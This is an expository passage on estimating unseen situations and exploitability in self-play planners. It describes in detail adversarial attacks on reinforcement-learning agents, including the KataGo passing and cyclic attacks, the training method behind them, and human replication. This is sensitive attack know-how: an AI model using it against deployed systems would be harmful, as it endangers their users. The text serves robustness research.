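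Dependence between types can cause the opposite error, an overestimate. An unusual encounter may contain several new features at once, such as a horse, a rider and a trailer. If 25 encounters each introduce ten features that never appear again, 250 features have been seen once, although only 25 encounters contained anything new. Lee and Böhme find in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* that people who ignore dependence between parts of a program considerably overestimate the remaining risk.

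### Situations seen too rarely to learn

A planner that has met a situation once has probably not learned to handle it. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore raise the threshold from one example to τ examples:

B_n(τ) = Σ P(x), over all types x with N_n(x) < τ

Here P(x) is the probability of type x and N_n(x) is how often it occurred among n examples. When τ is 1, B is the missing mass.

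Good-Turing extends to this case, because the types seen exactly k times have a combined probability of about (k + 1)f_{k+1}/n. Adding these up for k from 0 to 4 gives the share of the sample from types seen one to five times. If such types account for 1,000 of the fleet's 100,000 encounters, the blind-spot mass for a threshold of five is about 1%, four times the missing mass.

Pal and colleagues calculated the blind-spot mass for two datasets. The first was 1,674 short wrist-sensor recordings of 12 activities, divided finely into types by activity, tilt and intensity of movement. The second was 275 hospital admissions, divided by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. In both, types with fewer than five examples made up 94.9% of the total probability. The researchers take this as evidence that such gaps are a general problem in machine learning.

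The agreement between the two figures is weak evidence for that, because the result depends on how finely the researchers divided the data. In another set of sensor recordings, they counted 14 types using activity alone and 78 after adding tilt and intensity, and the blind-spot mass rose accordingly. With only 275 admissions and many possible diagnoses, a high figure is not surprising.

The paper also presents its method as an application of Good-Turing, but its results use a simpler calculation that sets each type's probability equal to its share of the sample. This gives unseen types a probability of zero, so it leaves out the missing mass.

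The idea is still useful, because it connects coverage to performance. If A_s is the accuracy on types with enough examples and A_b is the accuracy on the rest, overall accuracy is

A = (1 − B) · A_s + B · A_b

With B at 20%, A_s at 95% and A_b at 60%, overall accuracy is 88%. The formula shows how much an engineer could gain by collecting examples of rare types, but only if someone has measured A_b, which is hard because rare types also have few test examples.

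Five examples would be far too few for most of what a planner has to learn, such as the three-way merges in Gigaflow. The number needed probably varies by situation, and developers usually discover it only by testing the trained planner.

### Measuring the variety of opponents

A feature such as "oncoming vehicle" carries little information about how the other driver will respond to the planner. Researchers can measure variety in opponents' strategies with a table of average results for every pairing of policies, like the one that policy-space response oracles maintain. Two opponents count as different only if they get different results against the same policies, so two that look different may be duplicates.

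*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* reduces such a table to one number, the effective diversity:

d = Σ_i Σ_j p_i · p_j · max(A_ij, 0)

A_ij is policy i's average payoff against policy j, and p_i is policy i's share of the equilibrium mixture of the policies on the list. For rock, paper and scissors, each share is 1/3 and three of the nine ordered pairings are wins worth one point, so d is 3 × 1/9 = 1/3. Adding a second copy of rock leaves d unchanged, because the two copies split rock's share. If one policy beats all the others, its share is one and d is zero.

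A more varied population isn't necessarily harder to exploit. Suppose rock-paper-scissors has a fourth option, dynamite, which beats the other three. A population of rock, paper and scissors has a diversity of 1/3 but loses every game to dynamite, while a population of only dynamite has a diversity of zero and nothing beats it. The table for the first population has no column for dynamite, so no calculation on that table can reveal the weakness.

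Another problem with measures that compare the rows of the table is that a policy can be unusual because it is bad. A policy that resigns every game has a row of only losses, unlike any other row. Adding it makes the population look more varied but gives the population no new way to defend itself.

Adding a stronger policy can even make the equilibrium of the table more exploitable. Consider a game with three strategies in which B beats A by 0.1 points, C beats B by 1 point, and A and C tie. If the list contains only A, the exploitability is 0.1. Once B is added, the equilibrium of the table is to always play B, because B beats A. The exploitability then rises to 1, because C beats B. A mixture of about 91% A and 9% B would lose at most about 0.09, but an algorithm that has not yet found C has no basis for choosing it.

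Adding a member to a population never makes its best mixture worse, since the mixture can leave the new member out. The best mixture improves only if the new member allows one that does better against the whole game, including strategies that are not on the list. A useful measure of variety must therefore consider which strategies the population can produce by mixing its members, as well as how the members' results differ. In a large game, researchers can check the benefit only by training new adversaries against the population.

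### What the estimates assume

All the probability estimates assume a fixed source of encounters. Self-play violates this assumption because both the planner and its opponents change during training. If a type of near-collision was common among early copies of the planner but never occurred among the final ones, its frequency over all of training is a poor estimate of how often the final planner will meet it. A developer can get a better estimate by freezing the planner and collecting a new sample, but that estimate applies only to traffic like that in the sample. An adaptive opponent violates the assumption most directly because it chooses which situations the planner meets.

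Security testing has a similar limit. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the Good-Turing estimate as the chance that an attacker will find a flaw the tester missed, provided the attacker doesn't have more resources or a more efficient fuzzer than the tester.

The encounters must also be independent. The 1,104 hours of driving that Schallau and colleagues analysed came from 500 minutes of simulated time, seen from many vehicles. If 20 drivers see the same rare event, it appears 20 times in the data and doesn't count as a type seen once. Good-Turing would then underestimate the missing mass. Overlapping recordings have the same effect. In the second set of sensor data that Pal and colleagues used, each five-second recording began 2.5 seconds after the previous one, so a brief movement could appear in two recordings.

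The division into types matters at least as much. If an engineer sorts all 100,000 encounters into a few broad types that each occur many times, no type occurs exactly once, and the estimated missing mass is zero. If the engineer instead records positions and speeds so precisely that every encounter is unique, the estimate is 100%. Neither estimate is useful. A good division groups situations that the planner handles the same way, but developers often learn where those boundaries lie only after a failure. Drivers and programmers would probably not think to separate two situations that differ only in a detail to which the network happens to be sensitive.

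### Seen situations can still cause failures

Even a perfect estimate of the missing mass would not give the failure rate, because a planner can also fail in familiar situations. Suppose the missing mass is 0.25%, and the planner fails in every unseen type of situation and in 0.5% of encounters with familiar types. It would fail in about 0.75% of all encounters. Two thirds of those failures would happen in familiar situations, and would remain even if every unseen type were removed.

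This is a realistic possibility, as two examples show. The Go programs had trouble with ring-shaped groups, and the driving policy that Wei and colleagues started from was hesitant.

Zhao and colleagues' proposed measure comes closer to what a developer needs, because it counts only tests that the car has passed. However, one success in each cell is weak evidence. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 independent tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate for a type of situation is below 1%. Schallau and colleagues' full list has roughly 5,000 classes, so meeting that standard for each class would take about 1.5 million tests.

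Ordinary driving cannot supply those tests for rare types of situation. A type that occurs once in 100,000 encounters would take about 30 million encounters to appear 300 times. Engineers therefore have to create most of the examples in simulation, which they can do only for types they already know about.

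## Why training frequencies do not bound what an adaptive opponent can cause

A planner that mishandles only one training situation in a million may still fail often against an adaptive opponent, who influences how common situations are and may be able to bring about a mishandled one in every game. The low failure rate in training is reasonable evidence of safety if situations are about as common in use as they were in training, which the Good-Turing estimate also assumes.

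### The density-ratio bound

Let B be the set of states that the planner mishandles, and let e be their share of training. Write μ(s) for the frequency of state s in training and d(s) for its frequency in deployment. If no state is more than C times as common in deployment as in training, then

d(B) = Σ_{s∈B} d(s) ≤ C · Σ_{s∈B} μ(s) = C · e

If the planner mishandles one training state in 100,000, and no state becomes more than ten times as common against an opponent, the planner will mishandle at most one state in 10,000. But each game contains many states, so the chance of meeting at least one mishandled state in a 200-move game could be as high as 2%.

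Reinforcement learning researchers call C the concentrability coefficient. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the largest ratio that any policy in a given class can produce, at any step and for any state and action. Here the planner's policy is fixed, so the class consists of the policies an opponent might use. If an opponent can reach a state that never occurs in training, C is infinite.

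For ordinary changes, such as a different mix of traffic, C may be small enough for the bound to be useful. But suppose an opponent can always reach some state s in B. Then C is at least 1/μ(s) and e is at least μ(s), so the bound C · e is at least 1 and rules nothing out. A more useful quantity is the highest probability of entering B that any opponent can cause. That depends on the rules of the game and the planner's policy, not on how often B came up in training.

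### A losing position behind 20 choices

Suppose a game has 20 points at which the opponent chooses between two moves, and exactly one sequence of choices leads to a position that the planner loses. The planner wins after every other sequence. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 sequences, so an opponent who chooses at random finds the losing position about once in a million games. The chance that a million training games miss it is

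(1 − 1/2^20)^1,000,000 ≈ 39%

A developer would need to run about 3.1 million games for a 95% chance of seeing the losing path once, but an opponent who already knows the path can use it to win every game.

Self-play could make the position far rarer. If the copies rate the required moves as weak and choose each only 10% of the time, the path comes up once in 10^20 games.

Changing the training frequencies doesn't solve the problem. Xie and colleagues define coverability as the lowest value of C that any training distribution can achieve. They prove that it can be calculated by taking the highest probability with which any policy can reach each state, adding these probabilities over all states at each step, and using the largest sum. In the example, an opponent can reach any one of the 1,048,576 final positions with certainty, so coverability is 1,048,576. Random play already achieves this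 value, so no other training distribution can lower C. Making some positions more common makes others rarer, which helps only if the developer has some idea where the weakness is.

Coverability is much lower when many sequences lead to the same state. If only the number of times the opponent chose the first of the two moves matters, there are only 21 final states. Training could visit each in one game out of 21, and C would be 21. But the planner's network also has to treat equivalent positions alike, and Go programs fail to do this with some ring-shaped groups.

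### Finding the path

An opponent who doesn't know the path has to search for it. If the only feedback is the result of the game, a blind search may take about a million tries. If the opponent can recognise each correct step, it needs at most two tries per step, or 40 in all.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes a "combination lock", where the right action at each of H steps leads to the next state and the wrong one leads to a dead end. The only reward comes after the last step. Random choices take about 2^H attempts to find it, but algorithms that adapt their exploration to what they have observed need a number that grows only polynomially with H. *Bilinear Classes* (2021) proves that the number of attempts can grow exponentially, using a binary tree with 2^h distinct states at level h and a reward for one action in one state. A wrong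 branch in the tree leads to another new state with no sign of a mistake, whereas a dead end in the lock reveals the mistake immediately.

With 20 steps, the lock has only 22 states, while the tree has about a million. Once the planner is frozen, the attacker faces a one-player learning problem, so having few distinct states makes the search easier for the attacker as well as the developer.

An experiment by Timbers and colleagues suggests that a lack of feedback can stop an attack. They trained attackers against versions of a chess program saved at different points in its training. The attackers learned to beat the version saved after 50,000 training batches, but not those saved after 100,000 or more. The researchers believe that the attackers never found a first win against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from.

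An attacker can get around this by practising against a weakened planner. Tseng and colleagues started some of their Go adversaries from a network that had just learned to beat KataGo when it was limited to one search visit per move. An attacker with a copy of the planner can often create such intermediate steps, even if the full-strength planner offers none.

### What the training data must contain

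When there is no opponent, a learner needs data covering only the states and actions of the best policy, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. The amount of data required grows in proportion to C for that policy. If C is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the policy that produced the data.

*When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) proves that this isn't enough when there is an opponent. The proof uses two games that differ in only one payoff. The planner chooses A or B and wants a high score, while the opponent chooses X or Y and wants a low one.

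| Planner's move | Opponent's move | Score in game 1 | Score in game 2 | In the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |
| A | Y | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |
| B | Y | 0.75 | 0.75 | Yes |
| B | X | 0 | 1 | No |

In game 1 the planner should play A, because the opponent would respond to B with X. In game 2 it should play B. The data contain the equilibrium moves of both games, but an algorithm cannot tell from them which game is being played. However much of this data it has, any pair of strategies it chooses will have a combined exploitability of at least 0.25 in one of the games.

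Cui and Du show that data covering each player's equilibrium strategy against every strategy the other player might use are sufficient for learning an equilibrium and, in the worst case, necessary. The data need not cover situations that arise only when both players depart from equilibrium. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) finds that less coverage is enough under certain conditions.

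*Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) bounds the exploitability of policies that learn a zero-sum game by imitating recorded equilibrium play. The bound is a density ratio, C, times an error that shrinks as the number of recorded games grows. C compares the states that arise when one player switches to a best response against the learned policy with the states in the recordings. The paper also constructs a game in which C is infinite and the policy remains exploitable even with unlimited recordings and full knowledge of the rules.

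Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, show that a policy can match the experts exactly in every state they visit and still be highly exploitable. The recordings contain no information about what to do in other states, so an opponent can depart from normal play and enter states where the learned policy may do anything. If the experts visit every state, exact imitation recovers the equilibrium.

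*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) reports the same problem in a small experiment where two players moved around a three-by-three grid with 72 possible states. Policies that imitated equilibrium play remained exploitable by a roughly constant amount as the data increased. This amount was smaller, but still not zero, when the recordings mixed several equilibria and so covered more states.

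Unlike these settings, self-play keeps generating new games. Freihaut and colleagues show that a learner can avoid the dependence on C if it can query an expert for actions in states it chooses, including those a best-responding opponent would bring about. A self-play planner can also visit new states, but its copies have no incentive to visit states they evaluate as bad for themselves.

### Limits on real opponents

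The argument so far assumes an opponent who can find the path and follow it. Many real opponents know too little about the planner to do this. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) studied attacks that hide objects from military AI systems and found many infeasible in practice because the attacker would have to know too much or could not deliver the attack. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) adds that an ordinary cyberattack is often more practical for an attacker with access to the computers.

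These findings are less reassuring for a planner whose opponent needs only legal moves or ordinary driving to reach a weak spot. Attackers' access also varies widely between planners. Tseng and colleagues assume that the attacker can run the planner's network on any position but cannot see its weights. Anyone can get this much access to KataGo by downloading it and playing against it in private. A driver who meets an unfamiliar autonomous car can observe only its behaviour.

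The number of attempts an opponent gets also matters. In April 2019, OpenAI let the public play for a weekend against OpenAI Five, a system that had learned the five-against-five video game Dota 2 by self-play. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that it lost only 42 games, ten of them to one team. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that the first human win came after about 459 games. OpenAI had turned off learning for the event, so teams could repeat whatever had worked.

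Players had little time to search for weaknesses in OpenAI Five. GamesBeat reports that they played against it for an average of two and a half hours. All the games together amounted to 10.7 years of play, about as much as OpenAI Five generated in 12 minutes of training.

Players made a more determined effort to beat OpenAI's earlier one-against-one program at an event where they had more than 1,000 games to do so by any means. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* describes three types of exploit that worked. In one, a player repeatedly lured computer-controlled soldiers into a chase until dozens were following, a situation very unlike the program's training. Before the public weekend, OpenAI said it did not know how far clever strategies could exploit OpenAI Five. OpenAI Five's 99.4% win rate shows that it was hard to beat in a few hours, but a team with months of private practice might have done much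 better.

An attacker with only one attempt and no copy to practise on would have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding the 20-step path. But every car in a fleet may run the same policy, so many people could search for the same path, and anyone who found it could tell the others. If 1,000 people each tried 1,000 random sequences, the chance that at least one of them found it would be about 61%.

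The planner's own moves can also limit the opponent. The 20-choice example assumes that the planner's replies never leave the path. If each reply had a 10% chance of leaving it, an opponent who knew the path would reach the end in 12% of games (0.9^20). If the chance were 50%, the opponent would reach the end about once in a million games.

A planner that always plays the same move in a given position is the easiest to attack, since an opponent can replay a winning game move for move. Randomising its moves helps only if the planner has several good ones to choose from, and it doesn't prevent positions that an opponent can force whatever the planner does.

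### When unfamiliar situations are harmless

Unfamiliar positions do little harm to a planner with low exploitability. In a turn-based game without hidden information, a developer could guarantee low exploitability by limiting the planner's largest error. If the planner never loses more than 0.001 points on a move compared with perfect play, an opponent can gain at most 0.1 points over 100 of the planner's moves, whatever positions it brings about. Training instead reduces an average error, weighted by how often each position occurs, and that average can be low even when errors in rare positions are very large.

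Familiarity also matters less if the players have dominant strategies, which are at least as good as any alternative whatever the other side does. In game 2 of Cui and Du's example, B is dominant because it earns the planner more than A against both X and Y. Bergerault and colleagues prove that if all the recorded experts play dominant strategies, small errors in imitating them cause only limited exploitability. The recorded strategy is then each player's best response, so no player gains by steering play away from the recorded play.

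This result covers only opponents with the same payoffs as the recorded players. If careful driving is best for everyone who wants to arrive safely, recordings of careful drivers may be enough to prepare a planner for such people. A driver who wants to cause a crash may still put the planner in an unfamiliar situation.

### Training an approximate best response

Timbers and colleagues call their method of training an attacker to estimate exploitability approximate best response. Against the chess and Go programs, it worked as follows:

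1. The researchers froze the program under test.
2. The attacker chose its moves by tree search. Inside the tree, the tested program's network supplied the replies, without any search of its own.
3. The attacker played the move against the full program, which did search. Its own network then learned from the search results and the outcomes of the games.

The attacker's results give only a lower bound on exploitability, because the best response would do at least as well. In Go, two perfect players who switch colours would each average half the points. An adversary that wins 80% of its games with each colour therefore shows that the planner is exploitable by at least 30 percentage points. If the adversary wins only 10%, the test gives no useful bound.

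Timbers and colleagues tested their method on a simplified form of two-player no-limit poker, using three simple players whose exploitability they could calculate. They compared it with local best response, an older method that combines a shallow search with a hand-written rule for judging poker positions. The table shows how much of each player's true exploitability each method found.

| Player under attack | Approximate best response | Local best response |
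|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Acts at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Each of the two methods missed about a third of the exploitability of a player that the other method exploited almost fully. A single kind of attack can therefore make a planner look safer than it is, so researchers should try several kinds and report the most successful.

The method also found a weakness in a strong AlphaZero-style Go program that the researchers had trained. The attacker avoided passing until the board was nearly full. When both sides then passed, the attacker won under the computer's scoring rules, although the program had predicted its own victory until the end. The researchers' best guess is that the program had encountered such boards only early in self-play and had since lost the ability to evaluate them accurately.

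More search made the attacker's training take much longer but did not prevent the attack. In one game, the program's estimate of the value of passing fell from a certain win to 0.23 as it searched, but by then it had visited that move so many times that it passed anyway. The attack depends partly on the scoring rules, since human players would have removed the attacker's dead stones and awarded the program the win.

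### Three measures for Go programs

A win rate against one adversary does not show how serious a weakness is or how hard it was to find. Tseng and colleagues propose three measures to assess severity and difficulty without using training frequencies.

Human robustness means that the planner makes no serious mistakes that a person would avoid. The definition uses a hypothetical observer who knows everything about a game and can hand some of the planner's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The planner is human-robust if there is no point where that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. The observer chooses when the person takes over because people cannot be expected to predict where a superhuman program will fail. "Consistently" excludes lucky guesses, and "intentionally" excludes good moves made for bad reasons.

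None of the programs that Tseng and colleagues tested met this standard. The measure is also useful for driving, where a crash that most drivers would have avoided is hard to excuse. But a human-robust planner can still fail wherever people would, so the measure sets no limit on what a very capable opponent can do.

Training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an adversary that beats the planner at a chosen rate while using no more computation per move than the planner does. Suppose the planner took 20,000 GPU-days to train, and someone trains an adversary in 1,000 GPU-days that wins 80% of games against it. The planner's robustness at that win rate is at most 1,000 GPU-days, or 5% of the computation used to train it. It may be lower, because another adversary might reach the same win rate with less training.

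Training an adversary that wins half its games never takes more resources than training the planner again, since a planner wins half its games against an equally strong copy. Attackers who can obtain the planner's weights can reach this win rate without any training by running the planner against itself.

The computation needed to train an adversary also depends on where training starts. Tseng and colleagues count the computation used to train any earlier network from which an adversary began. This fairly measures the total effort, but an attacker who can download an existing adversary only has to do the additional training.

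Inference-compute robustness measures how quickly the planner recovers when it searches more before each move. Researchers compare how much the planner improves against an adversary with how much it improves against a copy of itself whose search is fixed. Suppose eight times as much search raises the planner's win rate from 50% to 90% against the copy, but only from 20% to 25% against the adversary. The extra search makes the planner stronger but does little to correct the mistake the adversary exploits.

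A defended program can do well on one measure and badly on others. With more search, some of Tseng and colleagues' defended programs recovered fairly well against certain adversaries, even though those adversaries had taken little compute to train and had won through mistakes that people would avoid. More search can therefore be a useful defence when a planner has time for it, but a driving policy like Gigaflow's cannot use it because it does no search.

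## How weak opponents beat superhuman Go programs

An adversary can beat a strong planner without being good at the task. Researchers showed this first with simulated robots and later against KataGo, which plays far better than any human.

### Robots that won by lying down

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked policies that control humanoid robots in simulated contests. In one contest, a runner must get past a blocker to reach a finish line. The runner observes its own body and the positions of the blocker's joints. Other researchers had trained these policies by self-play against old copies of their opponents, for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained an adversary against it for only 20 million steps, with a reward that depended only on who won.

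The adversary learned to drop to the ground and lie in a contorted position rather than block the runner, which fell over even though the adversary never touched it. It won 86% of games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker. In a sumo contest, where a fall means defeat, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but kneeling worked less well than ordinary play against two other victims.

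To test whether the runner was reacting to the blocker's posture, the researchers hid the blocker by giving the runner's network a fixed, typical starting position in place of the blocker's real one.

| | Ordinary blocker's wins | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Runner sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Runner cannot see the blocker | 78% | 1% |

When the runner couldn't see the blocker, it did worse against an ordinary blocker but was almost immune to the adversarial one. The adversarial blocker had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner observed rather than by physically getting in its way.

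The researchers also recorded the activity inside the victims' networks during games against an ordinary opponent and fitted a statistical model to it. Under this model, the activity during games against the adversary was extremely improbable, which is direct evidence that the adversary pushed the networks outside their usual range.

To win, the adversary had to find particular postures that led the victim to make mistakes, not just behave unusually. An opponent that moved at random produced network activity almost as improbable as the adversary did, but it won less than 1% of games in the running and sumo contests, as did an opponent that did not move at all.

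The attack worked much less well in a version of sumo with four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary controlling fewer joint positions (15, compared with 24 for the humanoids). Four-legged robots may also be harder to topple.

Extra training against the adversary cut its win rate over the runner from 87% to about 10%. But when the researchers repeated the attack on the retrained runner, a new adversary won at least as often as the first had. The new adversary lay on the ground and tripped the runner, whereas the first had not needed to touch it.

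### Training an adversary against KataGo

The humanoid policies did no search and were not superhuman, so a stronger planner might have resisted this kind of attack. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on the strongest KataGo network of the time. They could run the network on any position but did not use its weights. They trained their adversaries with KataGo's own training method, changed in three ways:

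1. **Victim-play.** The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. In self-play it would have learned from both sides, and so partly learned to imitate its victim.
2. **A search that predicts the victim.** As in Timbers and colleagues' approximate best response, the victim's network supplied its replies in the adversary's search tree.
3. **A curriculum.** The adversary started with random weights and faced a series of stronger and stronger victims. It moved on when it won more than a set share of its games, at first half and later three quarters.

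The second change matters because an attack may depend on a mistake that most players would not make. Suppose KataGo would fail to answer a certain threat. An ordinary search scores the threat poorly because it models an opponent who defends. A search that uses KataGo's own network to predict the reply shows that the threat will work.

This prediction is imperfect because the simulated KataGo plays without the search that the real one uses. The researchers also tried running KataGo's full search at each of its turns in the tree. That predicts its moves much better, but takes roughly 4,096 times as much computation against a victim that uses 4,096 visits.

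The curriculum let the adversary begin with victims weak enough to beat. The strongest adversary's curriculum had 28 stages. The first victim was an early KataGo network without search, and later stages used newer networks. The last stages kept the newest network and raised its search from 2 to 131,072 visits per move. KataGo's training method also teaches a network to predict details such as which player will own each point on the board, so the adversary could learn even from lost games.

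### The passing attack

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, one after the other. Under the computer rules used in these tests, each player then scores a point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty point in areas that border only their stones.

The adversary secured one corner and scattered weak stones across the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. KataGo could easily have captured most of these stones, as FAR AI's *Pass attack* points out, but it passed first. The adversary then passed too, ending the game. The empty areas on KataGo's side of the board bordered stones of both colours, so they counted for neither player, and the adversary won with its corner.

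In 250 games without search, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it predicted on average that it would win by about 135 points, but it was one move away from losing by about 86. The adversary's much smaller network estimated its own chance of winning at 98.6%, which almost exactly matched its actual win rate. Neural networks can therefore learn to judge these positions. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo had not learned to judge them because they were very different from the positions in its self-play games.

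Some Go players objected that this was not a real weakness, since human players would agree to remove the scattered stones and KataGo would win. But KataGo had trained with these computer rules at least as often as with any other rule set, and the researchers had switched off its optional features for human-style play.

A small amount of search stopped the passing attack. Against KataGo with 8 visits a move, the adversary won 15% of games, or 88% when it simulated KataGo's search exactly. It could not exploit KataGo at 32 or more visits a move.

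The researchers also wrote a patch that stops KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside its own secure territory. The adversary lost all 1,600 games against the patched program. However, the patch created a new weakness. In a standoff called seki, whichever side moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. The patched program cannot pass there, and one later adversary learned to set up these standoffs.

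### The cyclic attack

When Wang and colleagues trained a fresh adversary against the patched program, it found a more serious weakness. To follow the attack, a reader needs only a few rules. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to the group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling all of them. The attack has four steps:

1. The adversary builds a small group in an area where KataGo is strong. By ordinary standards the group is lost.
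2. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a closed ring.
3. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from the outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere.
4. The adversary fills the ring's last liberties and captures it, which usually wins enough points to decide the game.

In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. The adversary began its small group at move 20 and started to surround KataGo's stones at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that a person with a few months' experience might have found. It played elsewhere and could not recover in the next 109 moves. In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture.

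The adversary gives up most of the board to build the trap, so it loses heavily when the trap fails. FAR AI's *Cyclic attack* presents ten sample games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

The attack also worked without the patch. The table shows the adversary's results against the original KataGo, with the adversary always using 600 visits.

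| KataGo's visits a move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this network is already superhuman at a little over 128 visits. At ten million visits, a move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The last two results are less precise than the others because 36 wins in 50 games are compatible with a true win rate from about 58% to 84%.

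The adversary took about 2,220 GPU-days to train, at most 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Much of the adversary's computation went into running KataGo with large amounts of search in the last stages of the curriculum. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

The same adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it as both Black and White. The researchers also let the public play it on an online Go server for a month, and it had a beginner's rating after more than 2,300 games. Its search still predicted replies as if its human opponents were KataGo, which may have lost it some games, though Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have made much difference. KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and a novice beats the adversary, so they cannot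 all be ranked in a single order of strength.

### Why search gave only partial protection

Because KataGo's search uses the network that misjudges the ring, it has to look far enough ahead to find the capture itself.

A Go expert on the team picked ten positions from games that KataGo had lost while searching with 1,600 visits per move. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win that game. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions.

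These positions came from games against an earlier version of the adversary. The final version, trained against more search, set deeper traps. In 25 of its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the ring was on average 8.4 moves from capture when KataGo missed its last chance, compared with 6.4 in 25 wins by the earlier version against the lower-search KataGo. The researchers then gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

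More search therefore corrects many of these mistakes, but an adversary that trains against a Go program that uses search can learn to create threats that the search doesn't reach.

### Other programs and human attackers

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, and its search predicted KataGo's moves even when it played other programs. Even so, it won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program.

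Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that someone else was running on a public server, and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 search visits per move. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the attack against three other strong programs, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

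The contrast suggests that the programs share a weakness but differ in which moves expose it. A person who understands the plan can adjust it when the opponent replies unexpectedly, but the adversary depends on predicting the opponent's replies accurately. The adversaries did not always transfer even between versions of KataGo. The passing adversary won nearly every game against the newest network, but its win rate against an older, weaker one fell to about 22% as it specialised.

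Pelrine's wins also matter for security because an attacker can find a weakness in a program anyone can download, then use it against one the attacker cannot copy or inspect.

### What is known about the cause

Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, with the ring complete in one position and broken in the other. They chose the stones so that the change had almost no effect on the score, the best moves or which groups were safe. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the positions very differently in two of the pairs, so the ring shape itself affects KataGo's evaluations.

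The researchers also compared the network's internal activity for the two positions. It was similar up to layer 25 of about 40, but in layer 26 a few channels, each holding one number for every point on the board, differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels changed in a later version of KataGo that had trained on ring positions. They did not stand out when the researchers altered a stone near a ring that was already broken. This evidence comes from a handful of positions, and Wang and colleagues caution that the mistake may start in earlier layers.

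Why the network treats rings differently is still conjecture. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggests that it counts the same liberties more than once. The network works out a group's liberties by passing information from point to point along the stones. In a ring, the information can travel all the way round to where it started, and the network may then count the same liberties again. It might therefore rate a ring with three liberties as being as safe as an ordinary group with many more. This would explain why KataGo is overconfident about rings, but the experiments on layer 26 do not test whether the network double-counts liberties.

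A KataGo developer has also explained why self-play did not correct the mistake. When two groups race to capture each other, the outcome depends on details such as how many liberties each has and how much space each encloses, and these details combine in an enormous number of ways. Self-play covers ordinary fights reasonably well, but rings are rare, and what the network learns from ordinary fights does not carry over well enough to fights involving rings. On this account, KataGo has many separate errors about rings, and an adversary that finds one or two of them has little reason to look for others.

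Both explanations could be true, since double counting could cause the error and the rarity of rings could let it persist. The second explanation is an expert's judgement. Researchers could test it by counting the rings in KataGo's self-play games and measuring how KataGo's accuracy varies with the number of similar examples.

KataGo's developers had already fixed several other weaknesses by hand. One involved ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board, often for dozens of moves. Go networks often misjudge whether the group will escape, so KataGo works this out with a hand-written program and gives its network the answer. The developers also added many variations of a complicated opening to its training. Such repairs work only for weaknesses that someone has noticed. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody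 who had exploited the passing or cyclic weakness before their adversaries did.

### The public games against OpenAI Five

In April 2019, OpenAI had members of the public play against its Dota 2 system to see whether creative or out-of-distribution play could beat it consistently, according to OpenAI's paper *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The system had trained against its current self in 80% of games and against older versions in the other 20%.

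According to the paper, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against OpenAI Five, and 29 of those teams won a total of 42 games. WIN.gg mistakenly reports 42 winning teams. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports 4,075 wins for OpenAI Five, while the paper's total of 7,215 includes 3,140 games that human players abandoned, some before play had begun. Without those games, OpenAI Five's win rate was 99.0%, not 99.4%.

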